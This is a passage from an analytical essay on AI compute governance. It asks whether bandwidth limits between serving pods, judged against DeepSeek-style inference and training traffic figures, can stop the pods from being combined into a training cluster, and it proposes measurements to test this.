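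The limit is easier to judge by how fast all the pods could train together. At 2.7 MB per second, pods that exchange 13.4 GB after every 100 batches need 82 minutes for each exchange. However many pods take part, they can process at most about 1.3 million tokens per second together, and training on DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion tokens would take about 134 days at that rate. Without the limit, six or seven pods could train as fast. With compressed tokens and a limit of 160 KB per second, each exchange takes 23 hours, and the pods together would train more slowly than one pod on its own.

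Token compression therefore determines whether the limit works against the best low-communication training that Scher and Thiergart thought likely. Compression would save less in practice, because encryption and message headers add data that does not compress.

Separate limits on incoming and outgoing data would help some services. SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* bases its costs on total tokens, including those in prompts. If a service reads 8,000 tokens for every 1,000 it writes, only a ninth of the 10,000 tokens leave the pod. An outgoing limit of about 300 KB per second would then be enough even without compression, and the margin would be about 44. Services that mostly write would benefit much less. The cloud company CoreWeave reports 441,740 output tokens per second from 68 chips of one rack, so 128 such chips would send about 1.8 MB per second.

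Larger sparse models should widen the margin, because gradients grow with the total number of weights while each token takes up about two bytes whatever the model's size. DeepSeek V4 has 1.6 trillion weights, according to Shan and colleagues, so its gradients would take up 3.2 TB. At the same speeds, the fivefold margin would become about twelvefold.

### Did the assumption fail, or only its boundary?

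There are good grounds to say that Shavit's assumption of low bandwidth between chips, taken literally, failed. Decode of DeepSeek-V3 sends slightly more data through each chip's network card than training did. Companies that serve models now also pay for fast links. SemiAnalysis found that a 72-chip rack produced up to 4.4 times as many tokens per chip as servers with eight Blackwell chips, when each user received 125 tokens per second. The racks cost about 13% more per chip-hour, so at that speed their tokens cost about a quarter as much. Traffic between the servers had an eighteenth of the rack's bandwidth, and the chips could no longer complete the transfers while they were calculating.

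A critic could still argue that moving the boundary does not save the proposals. The pod has to grow to 248 chips to hold DeepSeek's service, and the bandwidth limit has to rise 22-fold. Both changes also help a developer who wants to train a model, and better training methods could remove the fivefold margin that remains. The verifier would then have to find out what the chips are computing, and a bandwidth limit was attractive because it made this unnecessary.

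The argument for moving the boundary to the edge of a replica is that little data has to leave one. Each second, the 144 chips of a decode unit send each other about 2.7 TB and produce about 270,000 tokens, which take up less than 600 KB. Replicas that serve different users still don't need to exchange data. Scher and Thiergart drew their pod around a whole replica from the start, so newer figures change the pod size and the limit in their proposal but not its reasoning. Operators have also gone back to smaller groups of chips, and a government that badly wanted the limit could require smaller pods and accept more expensive answers.

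For ordinary training, the second view is much better supported, because a margin of 49,000 leaves room for large errors in every input. The first view becomes plausible if developers can reduce communication 10,000-fold on a large model. Published evidence does not yet show this, since Ansari's figure for training across continents at ordinary internet speeds was 10 billion weights in April 2026, less than a sixtieth the size of DeepSeek-V3.

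### Measurements that would decide it

The most useful missing measurement is the traffic into and out of a large commercial serving unit, recorded by destination over several weeks. It would show how much encryption, images and stored caches add to the token traffic. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it "a big unknown" whether some production workloads break the assumption. Their first priority is to repeat the trial on more representative hardware, which they expect to take little effort, but a repeat would help here only if the model filled several servers.

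Pod size needs a different test. An operator could serve the same model at the same answer speed on pods of 8, 32, 72, 128 and 256 chips, with both phases inside each pod, and compare the tokens per chip. If tokens per chip level off by 72 chips, regulators can keep pods small with little loss of efficiency. If they are still rising at 256, every efficient serving pod will also be a capable training cluster.

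To test the limit for training, someone would have to train a large sparse model across several pods with the limit enforced, using the best low-communication method available, and compare it with a model trained for the same time in one pod. The limit would have failed if the multi-pod model were clearly better, but the boundary would be in the right place if the single-pod model were as good.

It would also help to know how much a single pod could change a model that someone else has already trained, using reinforcement learning or training only a small share of the weights. If one pod could add dangerous abilities this way in a few months, no limit on its communication with other pods would prevent it, even if separate replicas never exchanged data.
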